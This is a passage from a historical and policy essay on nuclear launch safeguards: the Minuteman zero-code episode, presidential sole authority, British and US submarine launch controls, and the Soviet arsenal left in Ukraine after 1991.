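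These documents make it hard to believe that crews needed a number from outside before 1977. The denial could still be literally true. If the equipment in the capsule already contained the enabling code, as the command's history implies, the zeros may have been only the normal position of the dials, not the code. Blair says that he and thousands of other crew members knew the zeros as the code. Either way, the crew had everything it needed to enable the missiles, and the Air Force's sentence does not address that. Blair complains that the reply also described the procedure introduced in 1977 as the practice of the 1970s, without mentioning the change.

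The manuals establish what crews did, but the motive is less certain, because Blair's claim that the command meant to get round the safeguard rests mostly on his word. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar who reviewed Blair's information, backed him on the wider history. *The Nuclear Launch Code* (Commonplace Facts, 2020) quotes Lewis as saying that the command "generally resisted the introduction of technical safeguards" for fear that they would make the weapons harder to use in a war. Blair also alleged that the zeros violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive, NSAM 160. They almost certainly did not breach its terms, since it covered weapons in NATO commands and these missiles were in the United States.

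If Blair is right, the Strategic Air Command held both the missiles and the code, and it chose a setting that made the lock useless against its own crews. Anyone who inspected a launch centre would still have found the lock in place. McNamara knew it was installed and wrongly concluded that it was restraining the crews. A restriction designed to enforce itself had become compliance-dependent. To launch, the crews still needed two keys and normally a second vote, but they did not need anyone outside the missile force.

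After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair pressed it to activate the locks, mainly because terrorists might seize a launch centre. But according to the command's history, the Air Force made the change in 1977 because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. That meant longer shifts underground and letting one officer sleep while the other kept watch. The change cut the number of crew members by a third, according to Nuclear Companion. Blair writes that crews had been sleeping on duty for years, in plain violation of the two-person rule. Once the Air Force proposed to allow this officially, it needed a way to stop the officer who was awake from acting alone, so it removed the enabling code from the launch centre.

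### The code that unlocks and the code that convinces

A launch order today specifies the war plan, the time to begin, an unlock code and an authentication code, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). The two codes have different purposes. The crew compares the authentication code with one in its safe and treats the order as genuine if they match. The authentication code has no effect on the missile, so a crew determined to fire could ignore a mismatch.

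The President has neither of these codes. The 1988 Los Angeles Times article said that only the President or his successors had the enabling numbers, and many people still believe this. In his Arms Control Wonk letter, Blair wrote that the military holds all the codes that authenticate launch orders and unlock missiles, and that the President's codes are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to enable them. The President carries a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", that proves his identity to the officers in the Pentagon's war room. President Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months, which might have delayed an order from him but did not affect the locks on the missiles.

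As with the weapons in Europe, the military spread the unlock codes widely among its commanders in case an attack destroyed its main headquarters. Missile crews still don't have the code, but at a command post that has it and can transmit orders, the restriction depends on the people inside obeying the rules. Blair therefore concluded that in many wartime scenarios, a launch order that looked lawful to the crews might have come from a military commander and not from the President or a successor.

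The code also stops restraining the crews once they have received it. Blair and colleagues imagine a President who orders a small nuclear strike just before leaving the White House by helicopter. A selective code would unlock only the missiles chosen for that strike. But the President might release a universal code that unlocks everything, for fear of losing contact or to have a reserve plan in case some missiles failed. Every crew and command post would then have what it needed for further launches until somebody changed the codes.

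According to the 2020 article, such a change often took a full day at a missile base because staff had to bring new codes and equipment there. That delay may now be shorter. The U.S. Air Force announced in August 2024 that it had completed its first remote code change across the missile force, without sending maintenance teams to each silo. But remote changes don't solve the problem during a nuclear exchange, when a President would have the strongest reasons to leave the codes with the crews. The article expresses doubt that any system can be both flexible enough for a limited nuclear war and proof against unauthorized launch, and it recommends relying less on limited strikes.

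### Authority given in advance

Presidents have also delegated the authority to use nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the practice to April 1956, when President Dwight Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved wider instructions that let certain commanders order nuclear use in response to a major attack if they could not reach the President in time.

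Eisenhower worried about giving officers too much freedom, and Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned in January 1961 that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy still left the instructions in force. In June 1962 he ordered locks for the weapons in NATO commands. A lock could keep a commander from using a weapon before he had the code, but a commander who had both the code and advance authority was free to use his own judgment.

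Until 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, whichever of them had attacked. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise the orders that October, and he did. Among other changes, he told commanders to answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces.

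According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal delegation ended in 1992, when the commander of North American air defence lost a limited authority to use small nuclear weapons. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made it easier to do without delegation. Many of the documents remain classified, so undisclosed arrangements remain possible.

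### No lock on the President

President Harry Truman first claimed the decision for himself on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority. A 1948 policy paper, NSC-30, made this a rule. According to Knight-Boyle, Truman wanted to restrain overzealous generals, and only later did officials defend sole authority mainly as a way to respond quickly to a Soviet attack. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2019) notes in *NC3 Decision Making* that no statute specifies who may order a nuclear strike, although the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the President power over the transfer of weapons to the military. Kennedy told a foreign minister in 1962 that "History had given him this power" and that there was no logical reason for the President to have it.

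The President has no missile and no unlock code, so he is not a custodian. He needs other people to carry out his order, but he does not need them to agree with it. By Blair's account, the President can consult all, some or none of his advisers, and even the Defense Secretary has no role in confirming the order. In some exercises and real alerts, none of the main advisers joined the emergency call in time, which left the President alone with the head of Strategic Command. Once the President gives the order, the Pentagon war room sends it directly to the crews. Up to 400 Minuteman missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of his decision.

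Only the chance that somebody will disobey restrains a reckless President. The Air Force trains its officers to obey promptly and uses its reliability programme to remove those who seem likely to hesitate.

Major Harold Hering was training to join a missile crew in the 1970s when he asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. Radiolab (2017) interviewed him at 81 and raised his question again. The codes could match even if the president was not sane. Few people would want each crew to assess the president's state of mind before turning its keys. Wellerstein expects most readers to agree that the decision should not rest with the officer in the silo, and he asks who should make it instead.

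In 1974, as the Watergate scandal threatened Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange orders from Nixon. Blair thinks this may have been prudent, but he calls it legally dubious, unreliable and a bad precedent. It would have worked only if officers had listened to two Cabinet members who had no formal power to stop a presidential order. It also depended on the secretaries being saner than the President, and no procedure guaranteed that.

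In 2017 a former head of Strategic Command and the serving one both said that the military would refuse an illegal order. Blair was not convinced, because the crews would receive the order at the same moment as Strategic Command, and a message cancelling it would almost certainly arrive too late. Military lawyers have also pre-approved the existing war plans for certain circumstances, so a disastrous order could easily look legal.

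### Whether a second person should have to agree

Several proposals would give someone else a formal vote. They differ mainly in who gets the vote and what happens when that person is missing.

| Proposal | Whose agreement the President would need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Markey-Lieu bill, 2017 | Congress, through a declaration of war that expressly authorizes a nuclear strike | First use |
| Jeremy Stone, 1975 | A majority of a committee of congressional leaders | First use |
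| Betts and Waxman | The Defense Secretary, to confirm that the order is genuine, and the Attorney General, to certify that it is legal | First use |
| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | The next two people in the line of succession | Any use, unless nobody can reach them in time |

Supporters point out that any single person can be wrong, ill or badly advised. Wellerstein thinks a terrible decision is more likely to come from pressure in a crisis or from belligerent advisers than from a president suddenly going mad. To those who trust officers to refuse a bad order, he replies, "why not formalize it?" An informal veto leaves everyone unsure in a crisis whether an order will be carried out. It also gives the military the final say, which presidential control was originally meant to take away. Requiring two civilians to agree would keep control in civilian hands. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites,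 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

The main objection to requiring two people to agree is time. In some scenarios a President would have about six minutes to decide before incoming missiles arrived. An enemy who knew about the requirement might also try to kill or isolate one of the two people. These risks would make a threat to retaliate less credible. Wellerstein takes this objection seriously, but he notes that two-person rules and codes already create the same kind of risk further down the chain of command, and that the system could fall back on one person if the other was out of reach.

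The objection is much weaker when nobody has attacked and the President wants to strike first, which is why most of the proposals cover only first use. Some hard cases fall in between, such as a North Korean missile that appears about to launch, and Blair fears that Congress could not act in time. Wellerstein doubts that Congress would ever approve a first strike. If he is right, the congressional versions would in effect ban first use. A smaller group could decide faster but might just go along with the President. The case for adding one or two civilians seems strongest for a first strike that the President has had days to consider, because a few more minutes would matter little.

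As Blair and Wellerstein describe them, all these proposals are rules for the officers who transmit the order. The war room would still have every code it needed, so a President who persuaded its officers to ignore the second official could still launch the missiles. Giving that official part of the unlock code, much as the code for some weapons in Europe was divided between two custodians, would make the requirement self-enforcing even if the President and the war room officers worked together. But if the official died in an attack, the missiles would stay locked unless someone else had a copy of that part, and anyone with a copy could help the President get around the rule.

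## Ballistic missile submarines: crews able to launch without an outside code

Britain takes the opposite risk by relying on its crews to obey orders. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines, and the crews can fire them without a code from anyone ashore. They could therefore still launch if an enemy killed everyone in London with authority over the missiles. British governments chose this arrangement deliberately, and their case for it is probably the strongest one for leaving a restriction compliance-dependent.

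A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and hides in the deep ocean while on patrol. Britain has four, and has kept one on patrol without a break since 1969. The UK Government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* argues that submarines waiting in port for a crisis would be more exposed to a pre-emptive strike, and that sending one to sea then could look like aggression.

### Orders from a prime minister who may be dead

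Only the prime minister can order a launch. In a crisis, the prime minister may name deputies who would take over the decision if he or she died. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) is the fullest public description of the system. Gower is a retired rear admiral who was the defence ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command and control. Two cleared operators handle the order at every stage on its way to the submarine. On board, two officers other than the captain decode it and check that it is genuine.

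All this assumes that someone is left to give the order. Britain is small enough that one overwhelming attack could kill the prime minister and the deputies and wreck the transmitters. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of each submarine, with instructions for that case. Only the prime minister knows what it says. The commander may open it only after a long series of checks shows that such an attack has probably happened. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, according to Wikipedia's *Letters of last resort*. The government formally made the practice public only in 2008.

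Gower says the British system has no PALs, "either physical or electronic", because of this "last resort" policy. Each submarine sails with all the information needed for a launch. If the crew also needed a code from a ministry that no longer existed, they could not carry out a letter telling them to retaliate. Officials could put the code in the envelope with the letter, but the crew would then have it from the first day of the patrol, which by the custodian test is hardly different from having no lock.

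The letter is purely an authorization. If the prime minister has used it to order the crew not to retaliate, nothing on the submarine enforces that order, and the officers would have to choose to obey a government that had probably ceased to exist. This hardly matters for deterrence because, as Gower points out, an enemy can never rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation.

In peacetime, Britain's submarine missiles have no targets set, and the submarine on patrol is at several days' notice to fire. But Gower adds that every crew spends part of its patrol practising at very high readiness. The notice period seems to be mostly a matter of orders rather than built into the system, so it can't be relied on to hold back a crew that wants to hurry.

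### The key to the WE.177

In November 2007, the BBC reported that a British submarine commander could in theory launch without an outside code. The defence ministry declined to discuss the details, but told the BBC that PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" because a launch took a coordinated effort by key people in a crew of 150, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). The officers in charge would also have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order.

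The BBC also found that crews armed the WE.177, the last British nuclear bomb for aircraft, with a key in a simple lock, which UK Defence Journal compares to a bicycle lock. Walker (2019), in *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme*, puts the stockpile at 270 by 1977, and the Royal Air Force and the Royal Navy both had the bomb, at sea and on bases that included some in Germany and Cyprus. Britain withdrew the last of these bombs in 1998.

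According to the BBC, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, pressed for PALs in the 1960s. The Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders.

The last-resort argument barely applies to these bombs, because an airfield has telephones and no pilot carried a sealed letter from the prime minister. A WE.177 on a base in Germany was in much the same position as the American bombs that alarmed Holifield's committee in 1960, except that the aircrew and the guards served the same country. The key may have prevented accidents and idle tampering, but the unit that had the bomb presumably had the key too. The only remaining argument is the Navy's point about loyalty, which is weak because the submarine procedure already has a second officer check the first, and nobody takes this as an accusation.

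### The US Navy gives up its exemption

American missile submarines also went without PALs for more than thirty years. Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain, recalls in the Naval Submarine League's *Crimson Tide* that submariners "argued successfully for years" that a PAL would be redundant, because a launch was so complex and needed so many people.

John Weinstein, who worked on nuclear policy for the Navy, defended the arrangement in the Naval Submarine League's journal in the late 1980s. He quoted a 1984 Navy memo under which no submarine commander could fire without authorization from the President or a successor. Several officers checked the authorization separately, and different officers kept the various keys. According to a second memo, from 1986, these measures would stop even a "group of individuals" from releasing a weapon. That is hard to accept, at least for a large enough group,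 because every measure on the memo's list was either a way of choosing the crew or something that crew members controlled. The measures were self-enforcing against one officer, and probably against two or three, but not against all the officers who held the keys and made the checks.

By 1990 the Navy was the only service without PALs. It still argued that they were unnecessary and would make its weapons less of a deterrent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet 'Fail-Safe Review' to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990). But it was also putting nuclear cruise missiles on many smaller ships, which gave more sailors access to nuclear weapons. "There's absolutely no excuse for them not to have PALs," said Barry Blechman, who directed a Washington research centre. Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted outside experts to review the safeguards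 on all US nuclear weapons.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up such a review under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and the committee reported in 1992. Large parts of the report are still secret, but NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) confirms that Cheney asked the committee whether coded devices on sea-based weapons were desirable and feasible. According to Lyman, the committee recommended a control that would make a submarine launch depend on a message from outside.

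The U.S. Department of Defense publicly adopted the recommendation in *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994), which called for coded control devices on all nuclear weapon systems by 1997, "including submarines". A few months later, the U.S. Department of Defense (1995) explained that once the Trident missile's device was finished, every American nuclear weapon would have either a PAL or a coded control on the system that carried it. Lyman writes that the Navy fitted the control to every missile submarine in the summer of 1997 and put it fully into effect on 1 October. Since then, a crew has needed a code that arrives with the launch order.

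### Why the Americans changed their minds

Lyman reports two reasons. The first was that the Cold War had ended, so the committee was willing to let the submarines "stand a little further back in the fox-hole" if this reduced the risk of nuclear war and left a credible force. Defense Secretary William Perry likewise tied the 1994 changes to "the changed political situation". The second was the captain's peace of mind. Different organizations create the unlock code and the older authentication code and send them by separate routes, so a captain who receives both can be much surer that the order is real.

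Lyman insists that the control was not meant to stop a rogue crew from launching, and that the committee had examined that danger and found the argument for it fallacious. He may be right about what the committee wrote, but his account doesn't fit well with what the Navy built. A second authentication code for the officers to compare would have been enough to reassure the captain, and it wouldn't have blocked a launch. Withholding something the crew needs makes a further difference only with people who would launch without a genuine order. The committee's mandate also included "assurance against unauthorized use". Until the government releases more of the report, the best guess is that the Navy accepted a lock on its crews on the understanding that nobody would call it a lock.

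The lock restricted the United States less than it would have restricted Britain. Holland (1988), a retired American rear admiral who defended submarine communications against their critics, described the basis of US command as the rule that no weapon can be used without a positive order from the President or a successor. An American captain who heard nothing was already supposed to do nothing, so the lock enforced the rule without removing any option he had been allowed to use. In Britain, a lock could have stopped a captain from following his orders, because a captain who hears nothing for long enough is supposed to open a letter that may tell him to fire.

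Britain buys the same missile, so it could probably have had a similar control. Lyman notes that the American device had to leave the two navies' shared equipment unaffected. In March 1995 Lord Kennet asked in Parliament whether the British missiles would have coded devices too, and whether Britain alone would control them. The government wouldn't comment in detail, but the minister replied that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard, *HL Deb 07 March 1995 vol 562 c18WA*, 1995). A lock on an American-made missile would have made people suspect that the United States had a copy of the code.

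### How well the case for trust holds up

Defenders of the unlocked submarine argue that nobody is likely to board a vessel that no navy can find, and that, unlike the airfields that got the first PALs, it has no host government that could turn hostile. This is a good argument about thieves, but it doesn't address the crew, who are the custodians and are already on board. It also covers only the time at sea. According to Gower, British warheads stay on a submarine's missiles for its whole commission, about ten years, so they are presumably there in harbour too. The base has guards, though, and help is closer than it is at sea.

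Unreliable communications are a weaker reason for letting crews launch without an outside code than they seem, largely because of what submariners themselves have said. Weinstein, answering critics who called submarine radio slow and fragile, wrote that contact with submarines on alert had been "virtually unbroken" for two decades and that an order from Washington would get through. If so, a code sent in the same message would too. Gower is just as confident about the British system, which had never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than fifty years. He concedes that nobody can test it under the conditions that matter most, after a nuclear attack. Even so, for Britain the weak point is less the radio than the chance that nobody is left to transmit, and the letters are meant for a day when that happens and the submarine can still receive.

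In 2007 the defence ministry mainly argued that the crew itself was the safeguard. One disturbed officer can't launch a Trident missile alone, and the colleagues whose help he would need have spent months at close quarters with him, with every opportunity to notice that something is wrong. It would be hard to design a better check on an individual. But the figure of 150 crew members is misleading, since the ministry itself spoke of "key individuals", and most of the crew have to trust the few who have checked the order.

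Requiring more people to take part also helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose a launch needs four officers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of agreeing to an unauthorized one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four agree is one in a trillion. But if the same false belief would persuade all of them, for instance that London has been destroyed, the chance that all four agree is the chance that they come to believe it. This could happen in a crew that has been cut off together for weeks with the same scraps of news. Screening for loyalty would not prevent it, because the officers would think they were doing their duty. The long checks required before a captain may open the letter are meant to prevent such a mistake, but they work only if the officers carry them out properly.

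The strongest British argument against requiring an outside code is that the lock would fail closed, meaning it would stay locked if something went wrong. Feaver's point that a lock gives an enemy more reason to attack the leadership applies most strongly to Britain, because killing the code holders would disarm its entire nuclear force. Britain could spread the codes among many command posts, as the Americans did, but it has much less territory to spread them over.

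A government could also fit a lock secretly, since deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. The answer that Kennet received in 1995 would have served deterrence equally well with or without a lock. But thousands of sailors and engineers would have to keep the secret for decades, and if it leaked, an enemy would know exactly whom to kill to prevent a launch.

The choice then depends on two small probabilities that nobody can measure. The first is the yearly chance that an unlocked crew launches when it shouldn't. The second is the extra yearly chance of a devastating attack because an enemy thinks a lock has made retaliation avoidable. If the two disasters are about equally bad, the lock is worth having when the first chance is larger than the second. The end of the Cold War made a surprise attack much less likely but did little to change the chance of a crew's mistake, which is a respectable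 reason for the American decision of the 1990s. Britain faced the same change in the threat and left its submarines unlocked.

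## Soviet weapons left in Ukraine: possession without the codes

The hardest case on Wiesner's 1962 list was a foreign power that had seized nuclear weapons and wanted to use them. Something close to this happened without a seizure in December 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved. Thousands of its nuclear weapons were left in the custody of an independent Ukraine, while Moscow kept the codes and the authority to launch them.

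Ukraine was an unusually capable custodian because its factories had built some of the missiles. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995), a study for a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Ukrainian plant had even made the coded locks for Soviet ballistic missiles, to designs from St Petersburg.

Counts of the weapons vary, especially for the smaller ones. The figures below combine counts from *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022), *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn 2017), and NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*.

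| Weapons in Ukraine, late 1991 | Missiles or aircraft | Nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|
| SS-19 long-range missiles, six warheads each | 130 | 780 |
| SS-24 long-range missiles, ten warheads each | 46 | 460 |
| Long-range bombers with cruise missiles | 44 | about 590 to 1,070 |
| Tactical weapons | various | about 2,600 to 4,200 |

Only the United States and Russia had more nuclear weapons than were left in Ukraine. About 30,000 troops of the 43rd Rocket Army looked after the long-range missiles, which stood in silos at two sites.

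Historians took longer to settle who guarded the stored warheads. Mariana Budjeryn wrote in *Inheriting the Bomb*, the main scholarly history of the episode, that Moscow kept control of the three central stores. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, disagreed in a forum on the book, *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). Ukrainian officials had told him in 1993 that their own people ran the stores, and retired Russian officers later confirmed it. Budjeryn accepted the correction, citing a former missile commander's book that puts the stores under Ukraine's armed forces from 1992. The Russian officers told Pifer that they had trusted the Ukrainians, largely because the two sides had served together.

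### Administrative control and a spoken veto

In December 1991 the former Soviet republics agreed to keep the long-range weapons under a joint command of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union. The leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were supposed to decide together on any use, over a special telephone line. But only the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the joint commander, a Russian marshal, could authorize a launch. Yeltsin also allegedly signed a secret decree that let him order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others, according to Sinovets and Budjeryn. The joint command ended in June 1993, and Russia returned to the Soviet arrangement, in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each held a set of launch codes.

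Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, claimed "administrative" control of the missile and bomber forces in April 1992. His government paid, housed and supplied the troops and asked them to swear loyalty to Ukraine, but could not order them to launch anything. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that all the soldiers took the oath but some officers did not. A Ukrainian minister, Yuri Kostenko, told the newspaper that nobody fully controlled the weapons. He said Russia had the launch button but "cannot remove the weapons from our territory without military force".

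Kravchuk also wanted to be able to stop a launch. He asked for a "blocking button", but a Ukrainian missile engineer told him that nobody could add one without Russia's agreement. Instead, he and General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, commander of the 43rd Rocket Army, shared a spoken code, and Mikhtyuk was not to carry out an order from Moscow without it. Ukrainian officials assured American diplomats that no missile would leave Ukraine unless Kravchuk gave his own order.

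Kravchuk's veto was compliance-dependent by the custodian test, since no equipment enforced it. In the forum with Pifer and colleagues, Budjeryn writes that it relied entirely on the loyalty of Mikhtyuk, the commander of the 43rd Rocket Army. De Andreis and Calogero report that Mikhtyuk swore allegiance to Ukraine only on 21 January 1994. By then the veto had depended on him for well over a year.

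Even if Mikhtyuk was loyal to Ukraine, he might not have been able to stop Moscow from launching the missiles. De Andreis and Calogero describe a Soviet arrangement that let the top leadership fire land-based missiles directly, without the lower ranks. If it still worked, Moscow did not need his cooperation. Ukraine had cruder ways to block a launch, such as parking a truck on the roof of a silo, and these would have worked whether or not he was loyal. Possessing the missiles therefore let Ukraine obstruct a launch but not order one.

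### People watching people

Published accounts disagree about how much the Soviet Union relied on locks. Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, wrote that the Soviets never had PALs and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". Americans offered to share the technology from 1971 onward, but the Soviets showed no interest.

Soviet nuclear weapons were closely watched. A launch from a missile control centre took at least three people. A defence ministry directorate, separate from the units that would fire the weapons, kept many of the warheads, and the KGB, the state security service, handled secure communications for the nuclear forces. These measures work well against a rogue officer. They are much weaker when the people enforcing them change sides, and in 1992 many of the people guarding warheads in Ukraine began working for a different state.

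Reed's account is almost certainly wrong about the long-range missiles. Anatoly Gribkov, a former Soviet general, implied that his country had technical controls of some kind. De Andreis and Calogero report that all types of long-range Soviet weapon were believed to have coded locks. Missile crews could not launch until senior commanders sent them the codes.

According to a US Defense Department history quoted by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, "preplanned launch codes" remained in the rocket army's own underground command centres, though authority to launch stayed in Moscow. If these included the codes that unlocked the missiles, Ukraine would have had much less to overcome than most writers assume. They were probably codes of another kind, because Budjeryn places the power to release the missiles in Moscow, as do De Andreis and Calogero.

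Reed may be closer to the truth about the tactical weapons. *Inheriting the Bomb* says that all of them had PALs. But General Yevgeny Maslin, who ran the defence ministry's nuclear directorate from 1992 to 1997, wrote that Russian forces were not fully equipped with PALs until 1993. Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian scholar, infers that the tactical weapons in Ukraine probably had no PALs, or that Moscow could not be sure they did. This would explain why Russian officials were in such a hurry to get the weapons back.

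They succeeded by May 1992. Kravchuk suspended the transfers in February, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads, and Russian officials threatened to destroy the remaining weapons where they were. The transfers resumed in April. Some military units in Ukraine still took their orders from Moscow, and a Ukrainian interviewed by RFE/RL recalled that when officers told the troops to send everything off, "they simply follow orders". The weapons that a Ukrainian commander might have been able to use at once were gone within about five months of independence, mostly because soldiers followed orders to send them away.

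### Six to eighteen months

The long-range missiles stayed in Ukraine, and they did have locks. According to published estimates, the locks could only have delayed Ukraine from using the weapons. Insiders claimed that the latest American PALs could deny use altogether, leaving the custodian with no usable weapon however long he worked on it.

According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, Ukraine would have needed 6 to 18 months to gain control over launches. They cite two works from 1993, a study by Martin DeWing and an article by William Kincade, but do not say which figure came from whom. DeWing and Kincade may have disagreed, or both may have been uncertain.

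Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, thought the initial cost of putting together a deterrent from the weapons in Ukraine "would be relatively small", and he called the locks on the cruise missiles "just gimmicks designed to buy time". In the remarks that Sinovets and Budjeryn quote, he did not estimate how long the work would take. De Andreis and Calogero were more sceptical. They doubted that Ukraine could retarget the missiles, and they described using the existing warheads in simple bombs as "a rather convoluted route" for a country that had most of what it needed to build such bombs from scratch.

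A lock can deny a state a particular weapon, but it can't take away the state's ability to make another one. Even if tampering had ruined every warhead, Ukraine would still have had the nuclear material inside them and many of the specialists and factories.

Nobody tested these estimates. General Anatoliy Lopata, a former chief of Ukraine's general staff, said the staff never received orders to work out how to take control of the missiles. The Federation of American Scientists writes that Ukraine initially announced that it intended to do so, which is hard to reconcile with his account. In 1993 the CIA and the Russian military reportedly noticed Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the control system. Sinovets and Budjeryn could not confirm these reports and point out that Russia had reasons to spread alarm.

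If the estimates are roughly right, the locks alone can't explain why Ukraine never had a usable missile. It had long-range warheads on its territory for about 54 months, from December 1991 to June 1996, three times as long as the highest estimate.

A delay of 6 to 18 months could still have mattered a great deal, because it would have given other governments time to react. Missile control centres automatically reported unauthorized attempts to a command post near Moscow, according to De Andreis and Calogero, so Russia might have learned of an attempt early. The locks had to hold until diplomats, lenders and perhaps the Russian army could make Ukraine give up the attempt, rather than just until soldiers arrived, as on an American airfield in Germany.

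### The costs that had nothing to do with the lock

Launch control would also have given Ukraine a rather poor deterrent against Russia. The SS-24s were newer and had been built in Ukraine, but their minimum range was about 2,000 kilometres, or 2,700 by Blair's figure, so Moscow and most other important Russian targets were too close to hit. The SS-19s could have reached Moscow, but their service life was due to end in 1998, and they used a highly toxic liquid fuel. Kravchuk worried that Ukraine could become "a hostage of its own missiles".

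Ukraine also depended on Russia to maintain the warheads. Yuri Dubinin, a Russian negotiator, wrote in Russia in Global Affairs that emergency maintenance had to take place where the warheads were made. Ukraine had some leverage because one of its factories serviced missiles in Russia, so the two countries could perhaps have struck a bargain. But such a bargain would probably not have survived a Ukrainian attempt to take over the missiles and aim them at Moscow.

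To keep a nuclear force permanently, Ukraine would have had to replace the warheads as they aged. In mid-1993 its space agency estimated that an independent weapons programme would cost $3 billion, according to a former director. The foreign ministry separately estimated that reprocessing the nuclear material would cost $400 million to $500 million a year, starting when the warheads expired in five to ten years. The Ukrainian economy was shrinking badly. Officials also expected isolation and sanctions, and nuclear power stations that ran on Russian fuel supplied about 30 percent of the country's energy.

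### From Lisbon to Budapest

In July 1990, before independence, Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, adopted the aim of giving up nuclear weapons. Memories of the Chernobyl nuclear accident were still fresh. After independence, the argument was mostly about when Ukraine would give the weapons up and what it would get in return.

In May 1992 Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made it a party to a Soviet-American arms reduction treaty. In return, it promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons. But disputes with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet made many Ukrainian politicians reluctant to hand over the weapons for nothing. In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament approved the arms reduction treaty with 13 conditions, rejected the promise to join the NPT promptly, and agreed to give up only 36 percent of the missiles and 42 percent of the warheads.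 Washington and Moscow refused to accept this as a valid ratification.

To make a deal easier to reach, Blair (1993) proposed keeping the warheads in Ukrainian depots, where American inspectors would monitor them. Ukraine could then be more confident that the warheads would not end up in Russia's arsenal and that it would be paid for their uranium.

In January 1994, the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium with reactor fuel, a deal worth an estimated $1 billion, and the United States would fund the destruction of missiles, silos and bombers. By November, Ukraine had taken the warheads off all 46 SS-24s and shipped 360 warheads to Russia. The Rada voted that month to join the NPT, by 301 votes to 8.

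On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine formally joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, which gave Ukraine security assurances. These were weaker than the guarantees the Rada had wanted, and the memorandum did not specify what would happen if a signatory broke them. The last warheads reached Russia in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

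### How much the codes explain

In a sudden crisis in 1992, Kravchuk would have had no way to fire a missile. By 1994, Ukraine could probably have gained control of the weapons if it had started at independence. The simplest explanation for why Ukraine gave them up is that it could never have used them. The Cato Institute similarly argues that the arsenal could not have served as a deterrent, because Ukraine lacked both command of the weapons and the means to maintain them. This is right about 1992 but less convincing about 1994.

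The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued the opposite in 1993. He thought Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because it could not defend itself against Russia with conventional weapons and no other state would give it a meaningful guarantee. Members of the Rada received a translation of his article along with a rebuttal by Steven Miller of Harvard. The next day, members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's article and none of Miller's. Kostenko thought that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made its territory safer. Sinovets and Budjeryn add that Ukraine started with far more nuclear industry and expertise than India, Pakistan or North Korea, which all built nuclear weapons despite poverty and foreign pressure.

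Mearsheimer was clearly right about the guarantees. Whether Ukraine could have had a usable deterrent depends on what counts as one. It could probably have learned to launch some ageing missiles within a year or two, but it did not have the billions of dollars that a lasting force would have cost. The most dangerous time would have been the months of work on the locks, when Ukraine would already have provoked Russia and alienated the West but would not yet have had a deterrent.

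Budjeryn attributes Ukraine's decision to disarm mainly to politics. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, she believes the NPT was "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to defy under heavy diplomatic pressure. The United States had made recognition of Ukraine's independence conditional on a promise to disarm. Pifer points out that Ukraine would also have lost its partnerships with the West and a great deal of aid and credit if it had kept the weapons. Budjeryn doubts that an absence of locks on the tactical weapons would have changed the decision.

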